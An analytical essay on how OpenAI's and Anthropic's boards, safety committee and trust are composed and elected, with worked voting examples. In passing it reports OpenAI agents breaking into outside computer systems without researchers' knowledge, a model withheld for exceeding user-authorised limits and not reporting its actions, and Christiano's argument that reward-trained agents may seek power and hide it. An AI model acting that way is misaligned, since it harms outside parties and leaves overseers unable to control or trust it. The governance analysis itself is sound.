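| August 2024 | Zico Kolter | Professor of machine learning | Member, then chair |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi | Infrastructure investor | None announced |
| July 2026 | David Vélez, Robin Vince | Chief executives of banks | None announced |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | Member |

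Altman returned to the board in March 2024. Summers has since resigned, and Simo became an OpenAI executive and gave up her seat. The Foundation's board now has eleven directors, and all but Kolter and Christiano also sit on the company's board.

The committee had little independence at first. OpenAI (2024) announced it in May of that year, put Altman on it alongside Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman, and gave it 90 days to make its first recommendations to the full board. Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team, had just resigned and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) suggested that his criticisms might draw scrutiny to Altman's oversight of the committee.

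Kolter, appointed in August, was the first academic specialist. When OpenAI introduced him, it emphasised his work on alignment and on how classifiers behave under attack. The next month Altman left the committee, Kolter became its chair, and its members gained the power to postpone a release until the company meets their safety criteria, as Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren* reported. The other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, who had respectively run a technology company, a military cyber command and a legal department.

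The banking research would recommend roughly that division of labour, with a specialist in charge and generalists to question him. Nakasone knows about cyberattacks, which have since become one of the clearest dangers from OpenAI's models. D'Angelo had also been on the board that dismissed Altman, so he knew how badly a board could misjudge the company's staff.

But the committee's power still depended on the company, because a board can usually reorganise a committee it created. The attorneys general of California and Delaware changed this in October 2025, when they made the committee central to the terms on which OpenAI could restructure. According to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, the agreements require OpenAI to put safety and security decisions before financial considerations, and Kolter is the only person named in California's memorandum apart from the state's attorney general,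 Rob Bonta. Kolter said the terms largely confirmed powers his committee already had.

Even so, OpenAI can't now weaken the committee quietly, because the memorandum requires the Foundation to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. His consent isn't required, though, and he might have to go to court to prevent a change he disliked. The terms reportedly also gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, Kolter included, who do not sit on the company's board. This makes it harder for one group of people to supervise itself, although nine directors still sit on both boards.

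In July 2026 OpenAI again chose directors from finance, appointing Vélez, who founded the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Vince, who runs the custody bank BNY, to both of its boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reads the appointments as preparation for an initial public offering, perhaps in 2027. Taylor said the two men's experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses and people.

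Their banking experience could help the board oversee safety, so it would be a mistake to count them simply as votes for speed. Vince was once chief risk officer of Goldman Sachs, so he may know better than most AI researchers how losses stay hidden inside a large organisation. Bank chiefs are also used to regulators who can demand their records. But a company about to list its shares has strong reasons to keep to its release schedule, and two directors chosen partly to reassure investors will presumably hear those reasons often. The public record does not show what either man thinks about the danger from AI.

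### A critic joins the committee

Seven weeks later, on September 9, OpenAI appointed Christiano, whose views on the danger are well documented, to its board. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgments of their answers. After leaving the company in 2021, he founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Raj recounts in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano arrived amid renewed scrutiny of the company, after its agents had broken into outside computer systems without its researchers' knowledge.

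Christiano's first act as a director was to publish an unusually blunt assessment, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three, and said these figures expressed his subjective beliefs and did not come from a model. They imply that, if no such loss occurs in the first year, the risk averages about 6 percent a year over the following two.

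He gave two reasons. First, AI systems may soon be able to do all of the research that improves AI, which could produce more progress in algorithms in six months than in the past decade. He thought this could happen within several months or take several years. Second, companies train agents to earn as much reward as they can, which could lead an agent to seek power and hide what it has done if that increases its reward. He wrote that recent incidents had shown this was more than a theoretical possibility.

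Christiano added that joining the committee was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge AI developers by results outsiders can verify. He was encouraged that the other committee members, the rest of the board and the leadership took the problem seriously.

Like Kolter, he votes on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee but only observes the company's board. He also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. The Foundation stated that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This prevents an OpenAI director from helping the government judge OpenAI or its competitors. It does not limit what he may do at OpenAI, but the government loses an experienced evaluator for that work.

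He spoke more freely in a November lecture in Toronto, where he said that if companies built AI as fast as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip". Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, also quotes his estimate of a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year people will be unable to live normally because AI has killed or enslaved them or caused collateral damage.

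About a week later, the podcaster Patel (2026) published *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Christiano, who Patel said was speaking as a private citizen. Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and said it would be significantly higher if developers skipped precautions that slowed them down. He thought there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if nobody slowed down. He doubted that the industry's "risk assessment and governance" were mature enough to detect when things began to go wrong.

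These figures do not all measure the same thing. The 20 percent covers collateral damage as well as a takeover, while the 4 percent in September was for an irreversible loss of control. The rise from 4 to about 10 percent in ten weeks still looks like a real change of mind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the director cited, among other evidence, hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. He may also have learned things on the committee that he can't discuss. Listeners can't tell whether he has, which limits how far a director can speak as a private citizen.

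He mainly proposed that AI companies stop improving their training algorithms until they are secure enough to prevent theft. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently gained enough access to systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic to extract most of their work on algorithms. If a company later slowed down for safety, someone who had stolen its algorithms could keep going. He estimated that better security would take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He conceded that few people share his view. He said a pause was reasonably likely if everyone at the two companies agreed to it, but according to Constantin, he did not say where anyone stood.

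### Can one specialist change what a committee does?

A second safety specialist may make it much easier for the committee to stop a release. The announcement of Christiano's appointment mentions no departure from the committee, so it probably grew from four members to five. If a simple majority decides, stopping a release takes three votes at either size. Suppose Kolter and Christiano both want to stop one, and each of the other three members independently has a 30 percent chance of agreeing. On the old committee, Kolter would have needed at least two of those three votes, and the chance of getting them was 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³, or about 22 percent. With Christiano's vote he needs only one, and the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent.

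The gain is so large because the three generalists decide separately. If they always vote together, perhaps because they rely on the same briefing from managers, the chance stays at 30 percent. Christiano might also disagree with Kolter, whose estimate of the danger is not public. The fifth seat still rules out a two-to-two split, which could have let a release through.

Specialists probably influence a board more through their knowledge than through their votes. Kolter has testified that his committee's requests for more data sometimes delayed a model, and making such a request requires knowing which data is missing. Two specialists can also check each other's reasoning, whereas a retired general has little choice but to believe Kolter if he says a test is adequate.

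Christiano could also resign. The OpenAI Foundation praised him as "an independent voice" and welcomed "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", so his resignation in protest would embarrass the company more than a little-known director's would. The public could draw conclusions even if he disclosed nothing confidential. Threatening to resign over small matters would weaken the threat, and he could resign only once.

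The strongest reason for doubt is that a release veto applies when a model is about to reach customers, and he thinks the danger could come earlier. A company could lose control while AI systems are improving each other inside its own data centres, or a thief could take the algorithms before any product exists. The attacks on Hugging Face began in a test of models, not in a product OpenAI had sold. The committee also oversees safety and security practices across OpenAI and can require measures to reduce a risk, which might include stronger security before further algorithm research. But the company's board, where neither specialist votes, has the main say over research plans and budgets, and there is no public example of the committee stopping research.

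He also has limited time, like most directors. Patel introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center, and he keeps his government post. A committee member with one day a week for a company that may release several models in a few months has to choose carefully which reports to read. As far as outsiders know, the committee has no staff of its own to read the rest.

Some people in the AI safety community make a more serious charge, that OpenAI has co-opted a critic. They argue that Christiano will say less in public because a director owes the company loyalty and discretion, and that his presence will persuade regulators and researchers that someone sensible is in charge. Critics also point to his history with the company. In an online discussion of his appointment, he acknowledged that he signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement when he left in 2021. The agreement restricted criticism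 of the company, and he had not mentioned signing it publicly before. He said he holds no OpenAI shares.

His conduct so far partly answers the charge. His statement in September was careful about OpenAI itself, but by November he was publicly urging it and its competitors to stop some of their most valuable work. In 2023 Altman complained about Helen Toner over much milder criticism in an academic paper, and neither Constantin nor Wilkins reports a similar quarrel this time. OpenAI may have become more tolerant of dissent among its directors. It may also have concluded that a director's warnings do it little harm as long as its research continues.

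Wilkins argues that Christiano's seat on OpenAI's board undermines his warnings, since someone who believes that AI might soon kill most people should be trying to shut the company down instead of helping to govern it. This is a weak argument against Christiano. If he thinks the company will carry on whether he joins or not, then reducing a 10 percent risk even slightly is worth a great deal by his own estimates. By the same reasoning, the appointment would be a mistake if his presence lowered the risk at OpenAI by a tenth of a percentage point but also reassured governments enough to delay rules that would have lowered it by half a point. Nobody can measure either effect, so people who agree about the danger can reasonably disagree about whether he should have accepted.

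Two months is also too short to show whether he has changed a decision. Calling the appointment token seems premature, because he had told an audience in Toronto that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them, and a company that wanted only a token specialist could have found one less likely to say such things. A stronger objection is that his vote is useful but in the wrong place.

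### Has the committee stopped a release?

Fortune reported that Kolter, in an interview after the restructuring, would not say whether his committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He later testified under oath that it had formally requested a delay twice. That testimony is therefore the best public evidence that the committee uses its power, though it comes from the committee's own chair.

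The most prominent model that OpenAI has held back is GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided in September 2026 not to release. Kolter's evidence came out at a trial in the spring, so this was not one of his two delays. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits users had authorised or for telling them what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. It was less likely than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks, and Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within bounds. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the delay to concerns that the company's researchers had raised. Neither account mentions the committee.

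Several explanations fit this. The committee may have asked for the delay and let managers announce it. The managers may have expected the committee to refuse and not submitted the model, in which case the veto worked without anyone using it. Or they may have decided alone, a week after an incident that had already stopped their training runs. The last explanation requires the fewest assumptions, but the evidence doesn't exclude the others. Similarly, a small number of formal delays is weak evidence of the committee's strength, because votes may be rare whether managers fear the committee or ignore it.

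Its silence after the summer's incidents is more troubling. By September 11, 2026, Kolter had not commented on them, and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that carried the story. Confidentiality protects frank discussion, but it does not obviously prevent Kolter, as chair, from saying whether managers had told him about an attack on another company.

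The committee also depends on the people who prepare its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assesses catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI says the team remains. If the newspaper is right, Kolter and Christiano may now receive risk assessments from staff who also work on the products they are assessing. Knowing which questions to ask would then help them only if someone at the company still has the time and independence to find the answers.

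## Who would choose such directors, and how?

Christiano sits on OpenAI's board because the existing directors wanted him. A company that wants directors who disagree about safety needs an elector who has the legal power to appoint them and is willing to choose people who may later oppose the elector's wishes. Few electors do this without outside pressure, so a board usually reflects the outlook of whoever elects it.

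### Why one elector produces a narrow range

Suppose a company has three board seats and 1,000 shares, of which one family owns 501 and the public owns 499. Under the usual rules, shareholders vote on each seat separately, so the family's candidates win all three by 501 votes to 499 and the public elects nobody.

Delaware lets a company adopt cumulative voting in its charter instead. Each share then carries as many votes as there are seats, and a shareholder can give all of them to one candidate. The family has 1,503 votes and the public has 1,497. If the public puts all its votes on one candidate, the family cannot keep her out, because it would have to give three candidates more than 1,497 votes each. The family still wins the other two seats, but the board now has a director the family did not choose, even if no shareholder wanted variety for its own sake.

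This only widens the range of shareholder views represented on the board. People who might be harmed by a model have no vote unless they own stock, and the public investors in an AI company may mostly want it to grow faster. A company that wants a director who argues for caution therefore has to give some votes to a person or group with a reason to care about caution.

### Anthropic's seven seats

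At Anthropic, a trust and the company's co-founders control the election of directors. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors through a single special share. According to Anthropic's filing, the seven co-founders have another single share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Neither share has any claim on profits. Buyers of ordinary shares divide the remaining 49.9 percent of the votes, so they are in the position of the public in the example.

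| Seat | Background | Who fills the seat now |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive and co-founder | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% |
| Daniela Amodei | President and co-founder, chairs the board | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% |
| Yasmin Razavi | Investor at the venture firm Spark Capital | Shareholders, with the founders casting 50.1% |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix, lead independent director | The trust |
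| Chris Liddell | Former White House official and former finance chief of Microsoft | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Physician, chief executive of Novartis | The trust |
| Vacant since May 2026 | Jay Kreps, a software executive, held it before | The trust |

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, holders of preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected one director by themselves before the listing. Razavi has that seat. The founders' vote now covers every seat outside the trust's four, so they can presumably choose her successor.

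The founders hold their special share through a company in which each of them has one vote. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can decide how to cast its 50.1 percent. Dario and Daniela Amodei, who are siblings, would need the votes of two other founders.

If the founders cannot form a majority, their votes are split in the same proportion as the ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Suppose one founder has left, the other six divide three to three over a candidate, and the ordinary shares favour her by 60 to 40. The founders' 50.1% of the vote then splits into about 30% for her and 20% against, the ordinary shares' 49.9% splits in nearly the same way, and she wins by 60 to 40. A deadlock among the founders would leave the choice to the ordinary shareholders,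 which gives the founders a strong reason to agree. They would still have some influence, since they also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, based on figures in Financial Express.

The arrangement depends on at least three founders staying. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus, reports that if fewer than three remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes back the share without paying for it after a further 450 days. Ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors that the trust does not. KSL reports that the board would divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes it slower for a hostile buyer to replace directors. The trust's share has no end date, so its choices will probably matter more as the founders leave.

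### The empty seat

When Narasimhan joined in April 2026, the trust's directors gained a majority for the first time, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* notes. Since Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, the board has had three directors from the trust and three others.

This matters because, according to loops, the chief executive breaks ties unless he has a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors wanted to hold back a model and the other three did not, Dario Amodei could settle the question. He presumably could not break a tie over his own dismissal. loops was describing the charter before the listing and expected the company to amend it again, so the rule may have changed. But while the rule applies, the trust needs its fourth director to outvote the others.

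Shortly before the listing, the board still had only six members, and no replacement for Kreps appears to have joined by the first day of trading. Anthropic prepared the largest share sale on record without the majority of trust-elected directors that its structure is meant to provide. A good candidate may need time to sell shares in a competitor or leave a government post, so the empty seat isn't proof of neglect. Still, six months is a long time to go without the director who would complete that majority.

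The safety and risk committee also seems unchanged. Reports of the listing mention no members besides Narasimhan and Liddell, so its votes could tie. Narasimhan's career is relevant to the work because drug companies must produce evidence of safety before they sell a product, and he oversaw that process at Novartis. Liddell has worked in government and corporate finance. Neither has trained AI models, and neither appears to have published an estimate of the danger like Christiano's.

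The Anthropic director who knows most about AI safety is probably the chief executive, Dario Amodei. He led research at OpenAI and in 2016 co-wrote one of the field's best-known early papers, on practical problems in preventing AI accidents. Anthropic's independent directors therefore depend on him to explain the technical risk, even though they supervise him. OpenAI at least has outside specialists on its committee.

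### How the founders could overrule the trust

One of the original ways to amend Anthropic's trust did not require any trustee's consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust, as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions. The majority required was to grow as the company's technology became more powerful. The article also called the trust a modest experiment.

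In October 2026, loops found nothing in the company's charter that let shareholders override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Later that month, Mowshowitz read the filing and reported that the founders "with the employees" can overrule the trust. The filing creates a class of shares for employees other than the founders. These shares have no economic value and carry votes only on certain limited matters, probably including overruling the trust.

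The trustees may elect different directors just because they could be overruled. Suppose they want a board that accepts at most a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw in a new model, while the founders and staff want one that accepts 4 percent. Overruling the trust would bring bad publicity and perhaps resignations, so suppose the founders and staff would tolerate a limit up to two percentage points stricter than they want. The trustees can then elect a board with a limit of 2 percent without being overruled. If the founders and staff cared less about bad publicity and would tolerate a difference of only half a point, the trustees could go no lower than 3.5 percent. In both cases outsiders would never see the trustees overruled.

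Anthropic's staff may be able to do by voting what OpenAI's staff did in 2023 by threatening to leave. They now have more money at stake because, according to The Tech Portal, employees other than founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading. But many joined Anthropic because it promised to be careful, so they might also protect the trust from founders who had lost patience with it, though no vote has tested any of this.

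### Who the trustees are

The trust has four trustees and one vacant seat. Neil "Buddy" Shah, its chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and was a managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain on foreign policy. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for research on banks and financial crises. Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard astrophysicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government on defense.

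The fifth seat opened in August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The trustees elect their own successors and serve one-year terms. They own no Anthropic stock, which removes one motive to favour profit, but Cuéllar's move suggests another, since a trustee who might like a senior job at the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers.

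In its filing, Anthropic describes trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Fontaine clearly covers national security, Bernanke public policy and Shah social enterprise. Stubbs knows a lot about scientific evidence and has written about whether research done with AI is reproducible, but none of the four has made a career in AI safety. Two of the original five trustees, Jason Matheny and Christiano, had worked on AI risk for years. Matheny runs the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Christiano left the trust for a government post in 2024 and now sits on the board of Anthropic's main competitor.

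Mowshowitz thinks the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Some other critics in the AI safety community want at least one trustee who understands the technology and works on the trust full-time, along with staff whom Anthropic cannot dismiss. They also suggest that an alignment researcher at the company report regularly to the trustees, and that Dario Amodei promise employees not to fight an attempt to remove him. That promise seems the easiest of these changes to make, and after the events at OpenAI it may also be the most useful.

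Anthropic has given reasons for choosing generalists. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic quoted Shah's view that the trust needed leaders who understood how AI was changing economies, security and the balance of power between nations. When it appointed Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) stressed AI's effects on jobs and the economy. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the data "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", which is close to what Tallarita wanted from directors.

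The trust's defenders add that its main task is to pick good directors, not to manage the company, and that this does not require a doctorate in machine learning. Trustees also reportedly see the company's reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards before release. This defence is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the trustees had used one of their four seats to put an AI safety specialist on the board. When neither the trustees nor the directors they elect have that background, they may not be able to tell whether a candidate's remarks about risk are well founded.

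### Boards that choose themselves and founders who choose everyone

The board of the OpenAI Foundation elects its own successors and, as Fortune (2026) notes, appoints every director of the company. This keeps investors from electing anyone, but it can also narrow a board's range of views without anyone intending it. In the earlier example, five directors would accept at most a 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 percent chance of a serious flaw. If the two most cautious retire, the other three might replace them with sensible people who think much as they do and have limits of 4.5 and 5.5 percent. The middle director's limit would then rise from 4 to 5 percent. The old board would have rejected a model with a 4.7 percent chance of a serious flaw by three votes to two, and the new one would approve it by three to two, although no director changed their mind.

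Choosing a newcomer can also become a fight when directors already disagree, as it did at OpenAI in 2023.

A scholar of boards that guard a company's mission told Fortune in June 2026 that the directors who cared about safety had left OpenAI. He also doubted that the restructuring constrained their successors any more than the 2023 directors had been. Christiano's appointment three months later contradicts the first claim. It may support the second, because he arrived about seven weeks before the attorneys general's deadline for a second director who did not also sit on the company's board. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the board would have chosen him without the deadline.

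Founders control several other developers. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a narrow majority at Google's parent company, Alphabet. Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, which now makes the Grok models and listed its shares in June. These founders can appoint a critic whenever they like and vote the critic out at the next annual election. Their control could let them protect the company from impatient investors or ignore warnings about safety. Either way, the board would include only the outlooks that one or two people were willing to tolerate.

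Investors have not discouraged founder control. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. This does not show that founder control raised returns, because investors may have accepted weak voting rights in the most promising companies.

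Anthropic's division of power resembles an older one at The New York Times Company, where a family trust holds most of a special class of shares that elects about 70 percent of the directors. A trust can preserve a purpose for generations. But the Sulzberger family chooses people to protect a newspaper it knows well, while Anthropic's trustees have to judge a technology that changes between their meetings.

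### Skills matrices and litmus tests

An elector who wants a range of safety outlooks on the board has to find suitable candidates. Many large companies publish a skills matrix, a table of which directors have experience in areas such as finance, law or technology. A nominating committee could add columns for safety outlook. Here are three of the invented directors from the earlier example.

| Director | Trains AI models | Finance experience | Chance of a major cyberattack if the company releases now | Most she or he would pay to avoid $1 of expected damage |
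|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lind | Yes | No | 2% | $1 |
| Marsh | Yes | No | 0.2% | $1 |
| Reyes | No | Yes | 2% | $1 |

If Lind is already on the board and the company has one more seat to fill, the first two columns favour Reyes, who would add a skill, and the last two favour Marsh, who would add a disagreement.

The objection is that this becomes a litmus test, a single question that decides whether someone gets the seat. A company that required every candidate to be worried about catastrophe would get a uniform board. Asking for a range of views is better, but if eight of nine directors are relaxed about the danger, the ninth has to be worried, so the last seat still depends on a litmus test. A published matrix would also label directors by their views. Colleagues might dismiss whatever the worried director said as predictable, and journalists would track her votes.

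A nominating committee could reduce this harm by keeping the outlook columns private and treating them as one consideration among several. It could also look for a candidate whose views are unusual for her profession, such as the worried executive mentioned earlier. But if the columns were private, shareholders and the public couldn't check whether the committee had sought a range of views.

### Written estimates and changing minds

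An interview is a poor way to learn someone's safety outlook, since nearly every candidate will say they take the risks seriously. The committee could instead ask for two written pages before the interview. The candidate would name the harms that worry them most, give a rough probability and date for each, say how long a delay they would support to halve each probability, and describe what evidence would change their mind. Lind and Marsh would give very different written answers, although they might sound alike in conversation.

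Candidates may write what they think the committee wants to read, but their past conduct is harder to fake. A candidate who once delayed a profitable product, or resigned over a warning that managers had ignored, has sent the kind of costly signal that Toner's paper described.

Directors' views can also change quickly. Christiano's estimate of the risk over the next year rose from 4 to about 10 percent in the ten weeks after he joined OpenAI's board. A company that had chosen him for the first figure would have had a director with a higher estimate by November. This is a serious objection to choosing directors for a particular estimate, but a weaker objection to asking for their reasons. Suppose a director had written in September that new mathematical results from AI systems would raise her estimate, and then raised it when they came. She would have shown the committee that she changes her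 mind for the reasons she gave in advance, which is a habit it should want in a director.

The company also cannot wait to see whose estimate was right. A year passes without disaster 96 percent of the time if the yearly risk is 4 percent, and 90 percent of the time if it is 10 percent, so an uneventful year barely favours the lower estimate. Smaller questions are more useful, such as how likely the company's next model is to cross a danger threshold in its own safety policy by June. If the model does cross it, a candidate who said 80 percent has a squared error of 0.04, and one who said 30 percent has 0.49. One question proves little, but a few dozen would show who tends to be overconfident. They would not show how much delay either candidate thought worthwhile, which is a matter of values.

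### Searching without management

Managers have an obvious interest in who supervises them, so a search for directors could leave them out. Critics of Anthropic have proposed that the trust tell the company's leaders nothing about a candidate until it has decided. Anthropic's audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, but KSL reports that the company used an exemption in Nasdaq's rules to put one of its managers, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors. The exemption is for companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because the trust, which was created to check the company's managers, can elect a majority of directors.

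This may matter less than it appears, because the trust makes the final decision about its four seats. How far the trustees rely on management's suggestions isn't public.

Managers know most of the people who could do the job, so excluding them from the choice makes candidates harder to find. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose 400 people in the world understand the most advanced models well enough to supervise their development. If three-quarters work for a developer or own shares in one, 100 are left. If half of these hold a government post or cannot spare a day a week, 50 remain, and if a third of those would accept, the company has about 17 candidates. Asking for a particular outlook might halve that. Conflicts of interest have already deprived OpenAI's board of Hoffman and, it seems, Anthropic's board of Kreps.

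Searchers can widen the pool by not requiring every candidate to have every qualification. Reyes could bring a worried outlook without having trained a model, as long as an independent director could explain the tests to her. Managers could give the trustees facts about candidates, such as business ties or earlier disputes with the company, without ranking the candidates. The trustees would need their own staff to check what managers told them, which further supports the critics' request.

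### Fixed terms and directors who act as delegates

If an elector gives someone a seat because she is worried about AI, she may feel she owes the elector votes that reflect that worry. She would then be acting as a delegate who carries out instructions, which her fiduciary duties do not allow. The board would also lose much of the benefit of having her, because a delegate can't be persuaded and has little reason to listen.

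If the people who elect a director can also remove her, as Anthropic's trustees can, they can correct a bad choice. But a director who expects to lose her seat if she disagrees with them is more tempted to vote as they would. The trustees also depend on one another, because each needs the others' support every year to stay a trustee.

Directors who served a single fixed term and could not be reappointed would not need to please anyone to keep their seats. The Federal Reserve works somewhat like this. Its seven governors have staggered 14-year terms, so a president can normally expect to fill only two seats in a four-year term, and the board includes people chosen by different presidents. An AI company could use shorter terms. With seven seats and staggered seven-year terms, one seat would open each year, and trustees who had become complacent would need four years to replace a majority of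 the board.

That slowness also protects directors who turn out to be bad at the job, and in AI, what a director knew when she joined might be out of date before even a three-year term ends. Fixed terms would mean little if the trust could still remove directors at will. As a compromise, the trustees could be allowed to remove a director early only for misconduct or neglect, or by a vote of four of the five. Shorter terms may also ease the deadlocks that Donaldson and colleagues modelled.

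### Pressure from outside

Shareholders usually press a company through votes, but at Anthropic they can't win one unless the founders allow it. A fund that proposed a policy on directors' safety outlooks would need the support of at least four founders. Investors can still sell their shares, which rose more than 34 percent on the first day of trading, valuing the company at around $2 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Employees can now see each day what caution costs them. The amended filing lists about $895 billion in purchase and lease commitments, with nearly $70 billion due within a year. A long pause could make those bills hard to pay, whatever the directors think of the danger.

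Dario Amodei promised that day that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its models, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He and the other founders are in a good position to keep the promise because no outside shareholder can replace them. But his promise does not replace directors who could hold him to it.

The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit, since owning about 18,000 shares, at the opening price, is now enough to bring a suit. The investors most likely to sue over a delayed model would want less caution, though such suits are hard to win.

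Governments have pressed companies over how their boards are structured. On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such committees. At Meta, Zuckerberg's votes would still decide who sits on the board, so he could keep the promise with a committee of directors who all share his outlook. The legally required committee that Fan and Nguyen propose would at least oblige him to seat some safety experts.

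The external auditor might improve a board's decisions more than the committee would, because an auditor who reported straight to the directors would give them a source of information besides the managers.

So far, the attorneys general of California and Delaware have had more effect than any other officials on who sits on an AI company's board. They had this influence because a nonprofit controlled OpenAI and needed their agreement to restructure. Neither has similar power over Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX, whose founders can choose directors without anyone's approval.

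## Why do directors so often keep disagreement to themselves?

A company may recruit directors with different views on safety and still hear little disagreement from them. In the few boardrooms whose records researchers have read, directors almost always approved what the chief executive proposed. Directors who leave over a disagreement rarely say so publicly. Directors may keep quiet because they fear for their seats or reputations, and they may also lack the time or information to argue a case. A more varied board would ease some of these problems and worsen others.

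### How rare open dissent is

The most direct evidence comes from eleven companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do*, read a year of complete minutes from each, dating from between 2007 and 2009. The minutes recorded what everyone said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings. Directors voted wholly or partly against the chief executive's proposal in 2.5 percent of decisions, and rejected it outright in 0.9 percent. Only 3.3 percent of votes were not unanimous. Managers almost never gave a board more than one option, so directors could usually only accept or refuse.

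Votes are a narrow measure of disagreement, though. Directors asked for more information on 8 percent of the issues and took some initiative on about as many. In 63 percent of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive. Two of the boards thought their chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One made the chief executive draw up a smaller budget. At the other company, the chief executive replied that the board's interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the original budget, which counts as agreement in the figures.

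Some decisions never came to a vote. When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, its chief executive chose the new one and told the board afterwards. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. Managers at an AI developer could likewise tell the board that a large training run is starting, rather than ask it to decide.

These companies were unusual because government ministers appointed their directors, and the minutes don't record what directors told the chief executive in private. But interviews with directors of large listed companies have found a similar pattern. As a rough comparison, if OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee reviewed 20 releases a year and objected as often as the Israeli boards did, it would hold one back every two years. Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay in less than two years, so his committee may have been more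 assertive than most boards, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how many releases it reviewed.

American boards keep their minutes private, so researchers have studied resignations instead. Listed companies must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission when a director leaves because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, collected 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives that S&P 500 companies disclosed between 2016 and 2024. The companies cited a disagreement in four. When the investor Peter Thiel left Meta's board in 2022, the filing mentioned no disagreement, but later reports said he had objected to the company's metaverse plans at the board meeting before he left.

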